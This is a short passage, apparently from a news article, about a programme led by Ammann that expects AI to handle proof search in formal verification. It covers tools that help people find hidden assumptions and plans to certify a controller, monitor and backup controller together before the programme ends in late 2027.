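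Ammann expects AI to take over much of the search for proofs, which would leave people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Its plan still includes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together. It also lists robots, aircraft and medical devices among possible applications. But these come after cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.
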